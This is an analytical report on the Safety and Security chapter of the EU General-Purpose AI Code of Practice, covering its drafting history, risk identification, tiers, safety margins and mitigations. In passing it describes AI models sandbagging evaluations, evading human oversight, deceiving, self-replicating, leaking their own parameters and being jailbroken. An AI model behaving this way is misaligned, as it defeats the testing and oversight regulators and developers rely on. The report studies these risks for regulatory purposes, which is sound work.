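# The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Legacy of Working Group 2

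## How three working groups' drafts became one chapter

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that offer large AI models in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose AI models, which are trained on very large datasets and can handle many kinds of task. The Safety and Security chapter is meant only for the few companies with the most advanced models. It describes how these companies should look for large-scale dangers in a model, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them if not, and report to the regulator.

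Nine of the thirteen experts signed the Safety and Security chapter. They had worked in three groups, one on assessing risk, one on technical safeguards and one on company governance. Their first two drafts had a heading for each group. The final chapter has no such headings, so readers have to follow the provisions through the drafts to trace what happened to one group's work.

### What the law requires and what signing gives

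The duties come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 covers all providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. And they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

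Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is one of these once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The experts assumed throughout that only a small number of companies would be in scope. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) warned in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they might have to change later drafts significantly if that number grew, for instance by adding more tiers so that the heaviest measures fell on the riskiest models. By March 2025 they thought that information from the AI Office had confirmed their assumption. The chapter's demands on staff, testing and paperwork make most sense if only a few companies have to meet them.

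Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art but doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill that gap. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must make sure that a code covers at least the obligations of general-purpose AI providers (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). The AI Office may then invite providers to adhere to it. The original Article 56 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025.

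Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show compliance by adhering to the Code, and according to the European Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), it gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than a company that proves compliance another way. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in another way that it meets them.

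Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter, call the Code a guiding document and add that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". All three earlier drafts contained the same caveat. Adherence therefore gives a company less than the "presumption of conformity" in EU product law. Under that presumption, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request, counts as compliant for whatever the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to make the case.

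Legislators have since confirmed this in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, which states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the European Union, 2026). In August 2025, Marcelin and Apraxine could still write that an implementing act might give the Code general validity across the EU, but the same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code that way. Codes can still be assessed for adequacy. The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code favourably on 1 August 2025, and under recital 41 providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed this assessment. The AI Office can still examine whether a given Signatory does what the Code asks, and so meets Article 55, because the assessment covers only the Code itself. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice*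 (2025) calls the Code a "voluntary rulebook", which is a better label.

### Four groups and three drafts

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the field, and with an eye to gender and geographic balance. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, and its four members did not sign the safety chapter. The other nine did:

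| Working group | Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and the chairs date the start of their work to October. In November they published a first draft, which they admitted was thin. It was full of boxed questions to the reader, such as what the tiers for grading a risk should be and what makes an outside evaluator suitable. They planned a three-level structure: Measures, then Sub-Measures, then key performance indicators, which would show whether a company was carrying out a Sub-Measure. Most of the indicators were still missing.

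The first draft drew 354 submissions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December 2024, with Commitments now at the top of the hierarchy and some trial indicators at the bottom, and drew 336 submissions. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, the chairs dropped the indicators and told readers not to expect them to return. They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The change matters because an indicator gives a regulator something fixed to check a company against. Without indicators, more depends on what the company writes about itself and how closely the AI Office reads it.

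The Code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025. That day, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, reported that it might take a couple of months more because officials wanted to align it with separate guidelines on the general-purpose AI rules and to win over the major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. The AI Office itself cited a need to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", in a quotation that the publishers' association STM reproduced in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration.

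These accounts are compatible, since a longer round of feedback is also a way to win over reluctant companies. There was certainly pressure, and the US mission to the EU had even called for the Code's withdrawal, as Stieffatre reported in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*. These reports don't establish how much the pressure contributed to the delay, compared with the wish to align the Code with the guidelines.

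A further delay looked likely at the start of July, when a Commission spokesperson mentioned the end of 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025) took this to mean that the guidance might arrive six months late, but the spokesperson was referring to the timing "to implement the Code of Practice", not to publish it. The final version came out a week later, on 10 July, just over three weeks before the general-purpose AI rules began to apply on 2 August.

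### From separate headings to ten Commitments

The division of work between the groups is easy to see in the first draft. Measures 8 to 11 came under risk assessment, Measures 12 to 14 under technical risk mitigation, and Measures 15 to 22 under governance risk mitigation. Outside these three headings were the taxonomy of systemic risks (Measure 6), which had its own section, and the Safety and Security Framework (Measure 7), a provider's standing rules for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

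The second draft kept the three headings but put four Commitments before them, covering the taxonomy, the Framework, the Model Reports in which a provider accounts for a particular model, and assessment along the model's lifecycle. The Model Reports had started out under the technical mitigation group's heading and the lifecycle rules under the risk assessment group's, but both were now shared by the groups.

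The third draft dropped the headings. It reduced the nineteen Commitments on systemic risk to sixteen and put them in a single Safety and Security section. The taxonomy was no longer a Commitment, the rules on collecting evidence moved into risk analysis, and decisions about whether to develop or release a model moved into the Commitment on whether risks are acceptable. The table below traces the sixteen Commitments back to the first draft and forward to the final chapter, which has ten.

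| Third draft (March 2025) | Final chapter (July 2025) | First draft (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| II.1 Safety and Security Framework | Commitment 1 | Measure 7, outside the group headings |
| II.2 Assessment along the model lifecycle | Measure 1.2 | Measure 11, risk assessment |
| II.3 Systemic risk identification | Commitment 2 | Measure 8, risk assessment |
| II.4 Systemic risk analysis | Commitment 3 | Measures 9 and 10, risk assessment |
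| II.5 Acceptance determination | Commitment 4 | Sub-Measure 9.3, risk assessment; Measure 14, technical mitigation |
| II.6 Safety mitigations | Commitment 5 | Measure 12, technical mitigation |
| II.7 Security mitigations | Commitment 6 | Measure 12, technical mitigation |
| II.8 Model Reports | Commitment 7 | Measure 13, technical mitigation |
| II.9 Adequacy assessments | Measure 1.3 | Measure 16, governance |
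| II.10 Responsibility allocation | Commitment 8 | Measure 15, governance |
| II.11 Independent external assessors | Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 | Measure 17, governance |
| II.12 Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 | Measure 18, governance |
| II.13 Non-retaliation protections | Measure 8.3 | Measure 19, governance |
| II.14 Notifications | Mainly Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Measure 20, governance |
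| II.15 Documentation | Measure 10.1 | Measure 21, governance |
| II.16 Public transparency | Measure 10.2 | Measure 22, governance |

Six Commitments disappeared as separate items between March and July, five of which had started under the governance heading. The risk-assessment material largely kept its structure, with identification and analysis each keeping a separate Commitment and only the lifecycle rules moving into another one.

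A requirement could lose its own Commitment without becoming weaker. Measure 1.3 keeps the yearly check on whether a Signatory's Framework is adequate and whether the Signatory is adhering to it. The Signatory must now also carry out the check sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been materially undermined.

The Code's promise on non-retaliation became weaker after the third draft. In that draft, from March, Signatories committed outright to not retaliating against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. In the final chapter, they undertake to promote "a healthy risk culture", and not retaliating is the last of seven examples of what indicates one. Workers keep their statutory protection because the EU's whistleblower directive still applies, as the chapter's recitals acknowledge.

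The right-hand column of the table shows the heading under which each provision first appeared, not who wrote it. The chairs described the four groups as "working in close collaboration", and the chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly signed the note that introduces the first draft's rules on systemic risk. The sections also depended on one another from the start. For example, the sub-measure on scientific rigour, under risk assessment, referred readers to the governance part for validation by outside experts. Hundreds of participants commented between drafts, and the drafts do not record whose comment changed which line. Tracing a provision to Working Group 2 therefore means only that it first appeared under the risk-assessment heading. The taxonomy cannot be traced to the group even in this sense, because it never appeared under that heading, although its subject matter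 is close to the group's remit.

### The cycle in Measure 1.2

What holds the ten Commitments together is a procedure in Measure 1.2, which the chapter calls the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. It has four steps:

1. The Signatory identifies the systemic risks stemming from the model (Commitment 2).
2. It analyses each of them, using tests of the model as well as information from elsewhere (Commitment 3).
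3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1).
4. If they are not, it puts safety or security mitigations in place (Commitments 5 and 6) and starts again at step 1.

A company that has added a safeguard must return to step 1, rather than step 3, and look again at what risks the altered model poses instead of simply marking the old risk as dealt with. It need not redo any part of the earlier assessment that still holds.

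A Signatory must complete the full process at least once before placing a model on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's acceptability has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, the default is to repeat the process at least every six months, with exceptions, for example where the model has not changed. Between full rounds, the Signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or a widening of user access. It also monitors the model in use and takes account of serious incidents. A worrying result from any of these can lead to a deeper assessment or a new full round. Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may go ahead with developing, marketing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

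## Identifying systemic risks

Commitment 2 is the first step of this cycle, and the later steps apply only to the risks a Signatory identifies here. If the Signatory overlooks a risk, it goes unexamined until the Signatory identifies it in a later round.

Measure 2.1 provides two routes for identifying systemic risks, one of which is an open search. The Signatory lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Safety and Security Chapter adds examples that the Signatory must draw on, such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The Signatory must also consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses, and any relevant information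 from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel of independent experts. It then examines the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which ones are systemic.

The other route is a list of four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. Every Signatory must treat these as identified, whatever else it finds. A company that thinks its model is useless to bioterrorists still has to include that risk at this stage and make its case in the analysis.

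### The four specified risks

CBRN risk covers attacks and accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. For both, the Signatory must consider whether the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to attempt an attack or significantly increases the damage they could do. A model might make an attack easier to attempt by guiding an amateur through a difficult procedure. It might increase the damage by helping an expert find software vulnerabilities automatically and attack more targets at once.

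Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It doesn't require an attacker. The possible causes in the definition include deception, power-seeking, self-replication and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models.

Harmful manipulation is the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. The definition singles out extended conversations and cases where people cannot tell that a model is influencing them. It also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, so a small part of the discrimination problem does fall under a specified risk.

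For every identified risk, Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios, which describe how the risk might materialise. This one-sentence Measure specifies only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which introduced scenarios as a separate Measure, was stricter. It required each scenario to include the pathway from the model to the harm and the sources of the risk, and it required Signatories to take foreseeable misuse into account. In the final chapter, pathways belong to risk modelling, which is part of the analysis. Sub-Measure 9.1 of the first draft, under the risk-assessment heading, had already called for providers to identify pathways to each risk.

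The scenarios matter because later provisions refer back to them. When a company tests its model, its testers must be at least as able to draw out the model's capabilities as the relevant misuse actors. A company whose scenarios include only a lone amateur can therefore comply with weaker tests than one whose scenarios include a well-funded group.

### Taking discrimination through the open route

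Appendix 1 gives criteria for deciding whether a risk outside the list of four is systemic. The three essential characteristics repeat the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities (those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models), have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

Six further characteristics support treating a risk as systemic. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to do disproportionate harm. The appendix doesn't specify how many of these a risk should have or how to weigh them.

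The appendix also lists possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, or things a model can do, such as planning far ahead or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, or things it tends to do, such as making up facts. The remaining thirteen are affordances and context, which include the tools a model can use, the number of its users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

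A provider can hardly leave large-scale discrimination off its initial list, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on. Two of the essential characteristics are also fairly easy to establish for a widely used model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how biased outputs from one leading language model could spread into hiring, lending and content moderation, because so many applications rely on it. The list of propensities includes "discriminatory bias", and, unlike the third draft, the final chapter also lists the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

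It is harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that it isn't, since much weaker models discriminate too, and end the inquiry there. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, cites research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood the dialect better. Another provider could point to this research, which shows that a risk can grow with scale. That comes close to one of the contributing characteristics, but it doesn't quite establish that the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

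A better argument for inclusion is that discrimination can depend on advanced capabilities because of how people use the models. *EU AI Act* (2024), published by Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and datasets, gives the example of a system that vendors market as good enough to process a person's entire history and legal situation and assign unemployment benefits. If only advanced models are good enough for an agency to trust them with that job, then discrimination in that job depends on advanced capabilities.

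Two careful providers could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The recitals narrow the choice a little. Where Appendix 1 is in doubt, Signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. They should also consider current trends in adoption and research. Since the provider must document its identification of risks in the Model Report, the AI Office can question a poor argument. But if the provider concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk and that conclusion stands, the provider need not write scenarios or run tests for it as one.

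### From six listed risks to four

The division into types, nature and sources comes from Measure 6 of the first draft, which was not under the risk-assessment group's heading. That it survived is weak evidence of any group's influence, because under the AI Act, codes of practice are expected to help establish a taxonomy along these lines, as the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted.

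The role of "nature" changed, however. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used it to describe risks, for example as sudden or gradual, open or hidden, intentional or unintentional. The second draft replaced these descriptions with reasons for counting a risk as systemic, alongside practical considerations such as whether providers could assess it. The third draft dropped the practical considerations, and the final chapter divided the reasons into essential and contributing characteristics.

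The list of compulsory risks shrank in two steps:

| First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final chapter (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| CBRN | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN |
| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
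| Automated AI research and development | Part of loss of human oversight; also a listed capability | Part of loss of control; also a listed capability | Part of loss of control; also a listed capability |
| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Example of a risk for potential consideration | Example for the open search |

The drafters stopped listing automated AI research as a separate risk in December, when they clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. In March they removed discrimination from the compulsory risks, but it stayed among the propensities, where it had been listed as "bias" since the first draft. They said they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better.

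Meanwhile, the open search became harder to avoid. Under the first draft, Signatories "may" consider additional risks. The second committed them to considering certain further risks, and the third required them to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The final chapter makes a structured search part of risk identification, so a Signatory has to look for risks to fundamental rights even if it then decides that none of them is systemic.

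### The dispute over the shorter list

Hugging Face objected to the original six categories mainly on grounds of evidence. It called loss of control speculative and CBRN a remote concern, and it thought persuasion depended too much on context to evaluate meaningfully in the model alone. It considered automated AI research at best a risk factor. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, though still hard to tie to measurable features of a model. It wanted more attention to accidental harm from premature deployment, such as faulty AI-written code causing a global outage. It also suggested that the categories were attractive because several large developers already had safety policies on the same topics.

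The second draft partly supports this suspicion, because its criteria for choosing risks included existing assessment work by providers, the scientific community or others. But the criteria also included recognition in major international frameworks, such as those of the OECD and the United Nations, so company practice was not the only basis. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft repeated the objection to the compulsory risks but welcomed the plan for regular updates to the Code.

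Hugging Face judged the evidence in 2024, and its judgement is most outdated on loss of control. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with limited human oversight, as already mainstream. Loss of control is harder to call speculative when companies routinely let models act by themselves.

The other criticism is that the shorter list favours AI safety concerns over fundamental rights. CDT argued that the third draft made it optional for providers to assess risks to rights, and even discouraged them from doing so. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in Working Group 2, also thought that the draft was moving away from protecting fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups warned that, as a result, outside assessors would examine only the risks that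 providers had identified.

How far the drafters are to blame for a narrow interpretation of systemic risk depends on whether the AI Act left them a choice. CDT blamed them, pointing to recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The chairs and vice-chairs said the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text. The drafters have the better case, since Article 3(65) uses the word "specific" and a recital can't override an article. Hacker and colleagues also read the Act this way, but criticise it because they see no clear reason why manipulation, discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models are responsible.

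Their question is awkward for the drafters too, because weaker models can also manipulate people, yet manipulation stayed on the list. A possible answer is that the final definition focuses on the significantly better persuasion, deception and targeting that a model adds. The second draft, by contrast, defined discrimination by model propensities, which made it hard to fit under a test about capabilities. Defining discrimination by the decisions that only advanced models can take over might have fitted better.

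The drafters' appeal to other laws is weaker. As CDT pointed out, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no fundamental-rights assessment. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind the company that builds a product on a model, but that company usually can't fix a bias in the model itself. These rules, one of the main protections the drafters pointed to, have also been delayed. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the obligations for high-risk systems will now start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

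The final chapter addresses part of this criticism, because it now requires providers to look for risks to rights. It keeps the specificity requirement, however, and providers are the first to apply it.

The list of sources gives the open route a good starting point for AI agents. Its capabilities include autonomy, tool use and planning, the features that Gardhouse and colleagues treat as distinctive of agents. They recount a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person. The losses were trivial, but a provider could describe the failure almost entirely in the appendix's terms, as a mixture of autonomous operation, unreliable performance and hallucination. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the AI Act does not adequately address the fairness of agents' decisions. Under the Code,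 a provider must assess that problem as a systemic risk only if it decides that the problem is specific to the most advanced models, or if the problem falls under one of the four specified risks.

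## Analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable

After a Signatory identifies a systemic risk, it has to work out how serious the risk is. Commitment 3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues divides this analysis into five elements. These may overlap, and the Signatory may need to repeat them as it learns more.

To analyse the risk of cyber offence, a company might begin with model-independent information, which is evidence that isn't tied to its own model, such as research papers, databases of past incidents, expert interviews and reviews of what competitors' models can already do. The company uses this information to design model evaluations, which are tests of the model itself. These include question sets, red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Some of the testing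 must be open-ended, so that the company might find abilities it did not think to look for.

In risk modelling, the company uses these findings and its scenarios to set out the steps by which a capability could cause harm, for instance from a newly discovered software flaw to a hospital without working computers. Risk estimation then gives the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a single word such as "moderate" or "critical" also satisfies the Measure. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was stricter, requiring best efforts to express the compulsory risks in quantitative indicators.

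The fifth element, post-market monitoring, continues for as long as the model is on the market. The company might collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

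### Standards for the tests

Appendix 3 sets standards for evaluations in the full assessment process, but not for the lighter tests between rounds. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate in the test setting. A score fails this standard if the answers were in the model's training data. An evaluation also needs external validity, meaning that its result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the result. The third draft had set a more concrete standard, the quality expected of a paper at a major machine-learning conference or in a top-quartile journal.

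The tests must also bring out the model's full capabilities through model elicitation, which can involve better prompts, extra computing time, additional tools or further training. Testers must guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could because it is under evaluation. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the misuse actors in the company's scenarios, and must match the tools that the model's users are likely to have. The general standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits how far a company can weaken its tests by assuming that attackers are unskilled or poorly equipped.

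Evaluation teams need expertise in both testing and the risk itself, along with enough time, computing power, staff and access to the model. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Since this is an example, a company could defend a shorter period for a simple, well-established test, and a difficult new test may need longer.

Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company doesn't need them if the model is about as safe as an accepted one, or safer, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. After a failed search, the company must treat the missing outside check as extra uncertainty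 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in principle makes a release harder to justify.

### The shortcut for similar models

The exception for similar models could be the more important one, because it also removes the duty to give outside evaluators free access after release. Appendix 2 applies it separately to each systemic risk. The company compares its new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. A model that advances the frontier should fail this comparison because it would score higher.

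In the third draft, the shortcut covered only models made directly from the reference model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. The chairs explained in that draft that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. The final chapter nevertheless dropped the requirement that the new model be made directly from the reference model. It also lets a company use any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication as a reference, even one that never went through the Code's assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

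This saves companies from re-examining old models whose record gives no cause for concern. But a clean record is weaker evidence than a full assessment, especially for rare and severe harms, so the evidence that the new model is safe is weaker too. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

### Tiers and the safety margin

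After analysing the risks, the company must decide whether they are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, based at least on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also justify why its use of these criteria keeps both each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

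Because one tier must remain unreached, a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. It must also describe in advance the mitigations that each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts matter because some safeguards, particularly in security, may take up to a year to put in place, according to the third draft.

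When a company compares a test score with a tier, it has to include a safety margin, because the score may be too low or soon out of date. The margin has to allow for changes in the sources of risk, weaknesses in the assessment and the possibility that safeguards will fail.

The following example uses invented numbers. A company sets a cyber tier at 50% of a fixed set of hacking tasks and decides that a model at this tier is unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Its new model completes 38% of the tasks. The company adds 8 percentage points because its testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and 6 points because later improvements may make the model more capable:

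38% + 8 points + 6 points = 52%

The measured score is well below the tier, but the total is above it, so the company must treat the tier as reached. It can't release the model as it stands. It could limit access to vetted users and block dangerous requests, then repeat the assessment. The model's underlying ability would still count as 52%, and the company would have to decide whether the new safeguards make that ability acceptable, allowing for people getting around them.

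The result depends heavily on the allowances. With 5 points for under-elicitation instead of 8, the total would be 49% and the model would pass. It would also pass, at 48%, if the company treated the two allowances as independent random errors and took the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of 10 points. Simple addition is better here because both allowances cover errors that are likely to make the measured figure too low. But the chapter prescribes no formula and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk and take account of the relevant uncertainties. The third draft called for a quantitative margin where possible.

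A company that thinks an 8-point allowance is too large can test again with a stronger team and better tools. If the score rose only from 38% to 39%, the company could reasonably argue for a smaller allowance. If it rose to 46%, the original allowance would have been about right.

Measure 4.2 then allows the company to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must act before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it.

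### Safety and security mitigations

Commitment 5 covers safeguards on the model's behaviour and use. The company can choose from a list of examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and widening access in stages, or it can find other safeguards. They must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The company must also consider how it releases the model. If anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the company can no longer rely on filters on its own servers.

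Commitment 6 is meant to stop people, or the model itself, from stealing or leaking the model's parameters. The third draft required at least security level 3 (SL3) on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, or an equivalent. It described this as protection against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state. Companies that expected stronger attackers had to aim for SL4.

In the final version of the chapter, the company writes its own Security Goal, stating which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must at least cover insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. This minimum is close to the third draft's description of SL3. The main loss is the explicit step up to SL4, since the final text refers only to "other expected threat actors".

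The final text is firmer on individual measures than the third draft. The draft gave encryption, background checks and similar measures as examples, while the final chapter requires the company to adopt the measures listed in Appendix 4 or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download.

### From intolerable tiers to unreached ones

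Most of this analysis comes from Working Group 2's risk-assessment section of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Measure 10, on collecting evidence, already included information from beyond the model, scientific rigour, elicitation and open-ended testing. Sub-Measures 9.3 and 9.4 contained the tiers and forecasts. The decision to proceed came from the section on technical mitigation, and outside testing came from the section on governance. The third draft set out the intermediate steps in a separate Safety and Security document.

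| Provision | First draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | At least one tier "intolerable" without safeguards | At least one "unacceptable" tier for each compulsory risk | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Forecasts | When a model will trigger risk indicators | When a model will have the capabilities behind each tier | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
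| Evaluations | "Best-in-class" | State of the art | At least state of the art |
| Decision to proceed | Conditions set by the provider, possibly with a cost-benefit analysis | Bring unacceptable risk down to an acceptable level first | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

Both drafts required a company to identify in advance a level of risk that it would not accept without safeguards. The final chapter requires the company to define a higher tier, but not to label any tier unacceptable. The company must still explain how it uses its tiers to judge acceptability, so a careful company will identify such a level in advance, but a less careful one can more easily postpone the decision until a model reaches that level.

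While Working Group 2's tiers lost some of their force, the decision rule, which came from the technical-mitigation heading, became stricter. The first draft allowed a company to describe conditions under which it could continue even after meeting its own conditions for stopping, such as presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final chapter has no such exception. The two changes interact, because how much the rule demands depends on how the company defines "unacceptable" risk.

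### Whether companies should set their own tiers

The chapter gives companies little practical guidance on where to set their tiers. If two companies had equally capable models, one could set a cyber tier at 40% of a set of tasks and the other at 60% of the same tasks, and both could comply if they justified their choices. The second draft had called for a scale that was "fixed and comparable" across Signatories. The chairs removed this from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

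Even a sensible risk tier can be hard to turn into a test. To illustrate a possible format, the third draft described a model that fully automates cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Few people would dispute that such a model is dangerous, but it is hard to decide which test score shows that a model has reached this tier. The final chapter gives no worked example.

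METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for a company's safety framework that draws mainly on the chapter. It has sections on accepting risks, similar models and timelines for reaching higher risk tiers, but it combines example language with placeholders, so companies still have to do much of the work themselves. In their statement on the final text, reproduced by Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs called on the AI Office to provide ongoing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

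Companies can't fill the gap with the best-known public benchmarks either. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) compared the content of benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of risk. The researchers reviewed five leading developers' public documentation, selected five commonly used benchmarks, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They used a language model to classify the six benchmarks' 194,955 questions, and built a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts to check its classifications.

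On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. These capabilities are central to loss of control, one of the risks every Signatory must assess.

Prandi and colleagues' finding is limited because they left out benchmarks for coding accuracy and mathematics, although coding skill is relevant to both cyberattacks and automated AI research. Their corpus also contained no agent tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question. Their list of thirteen capabilities omits the fourteenth in the chapter's final version, on infringing fundamental rights. The study shows that a company can't assess the risk of loss of control by reporting its results on popular benchmarks, but not that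 testing for it is impossible. The chapter wouldn't allow a company to rely on those results anyway, since it requires open-ended testing and proper elicitation.

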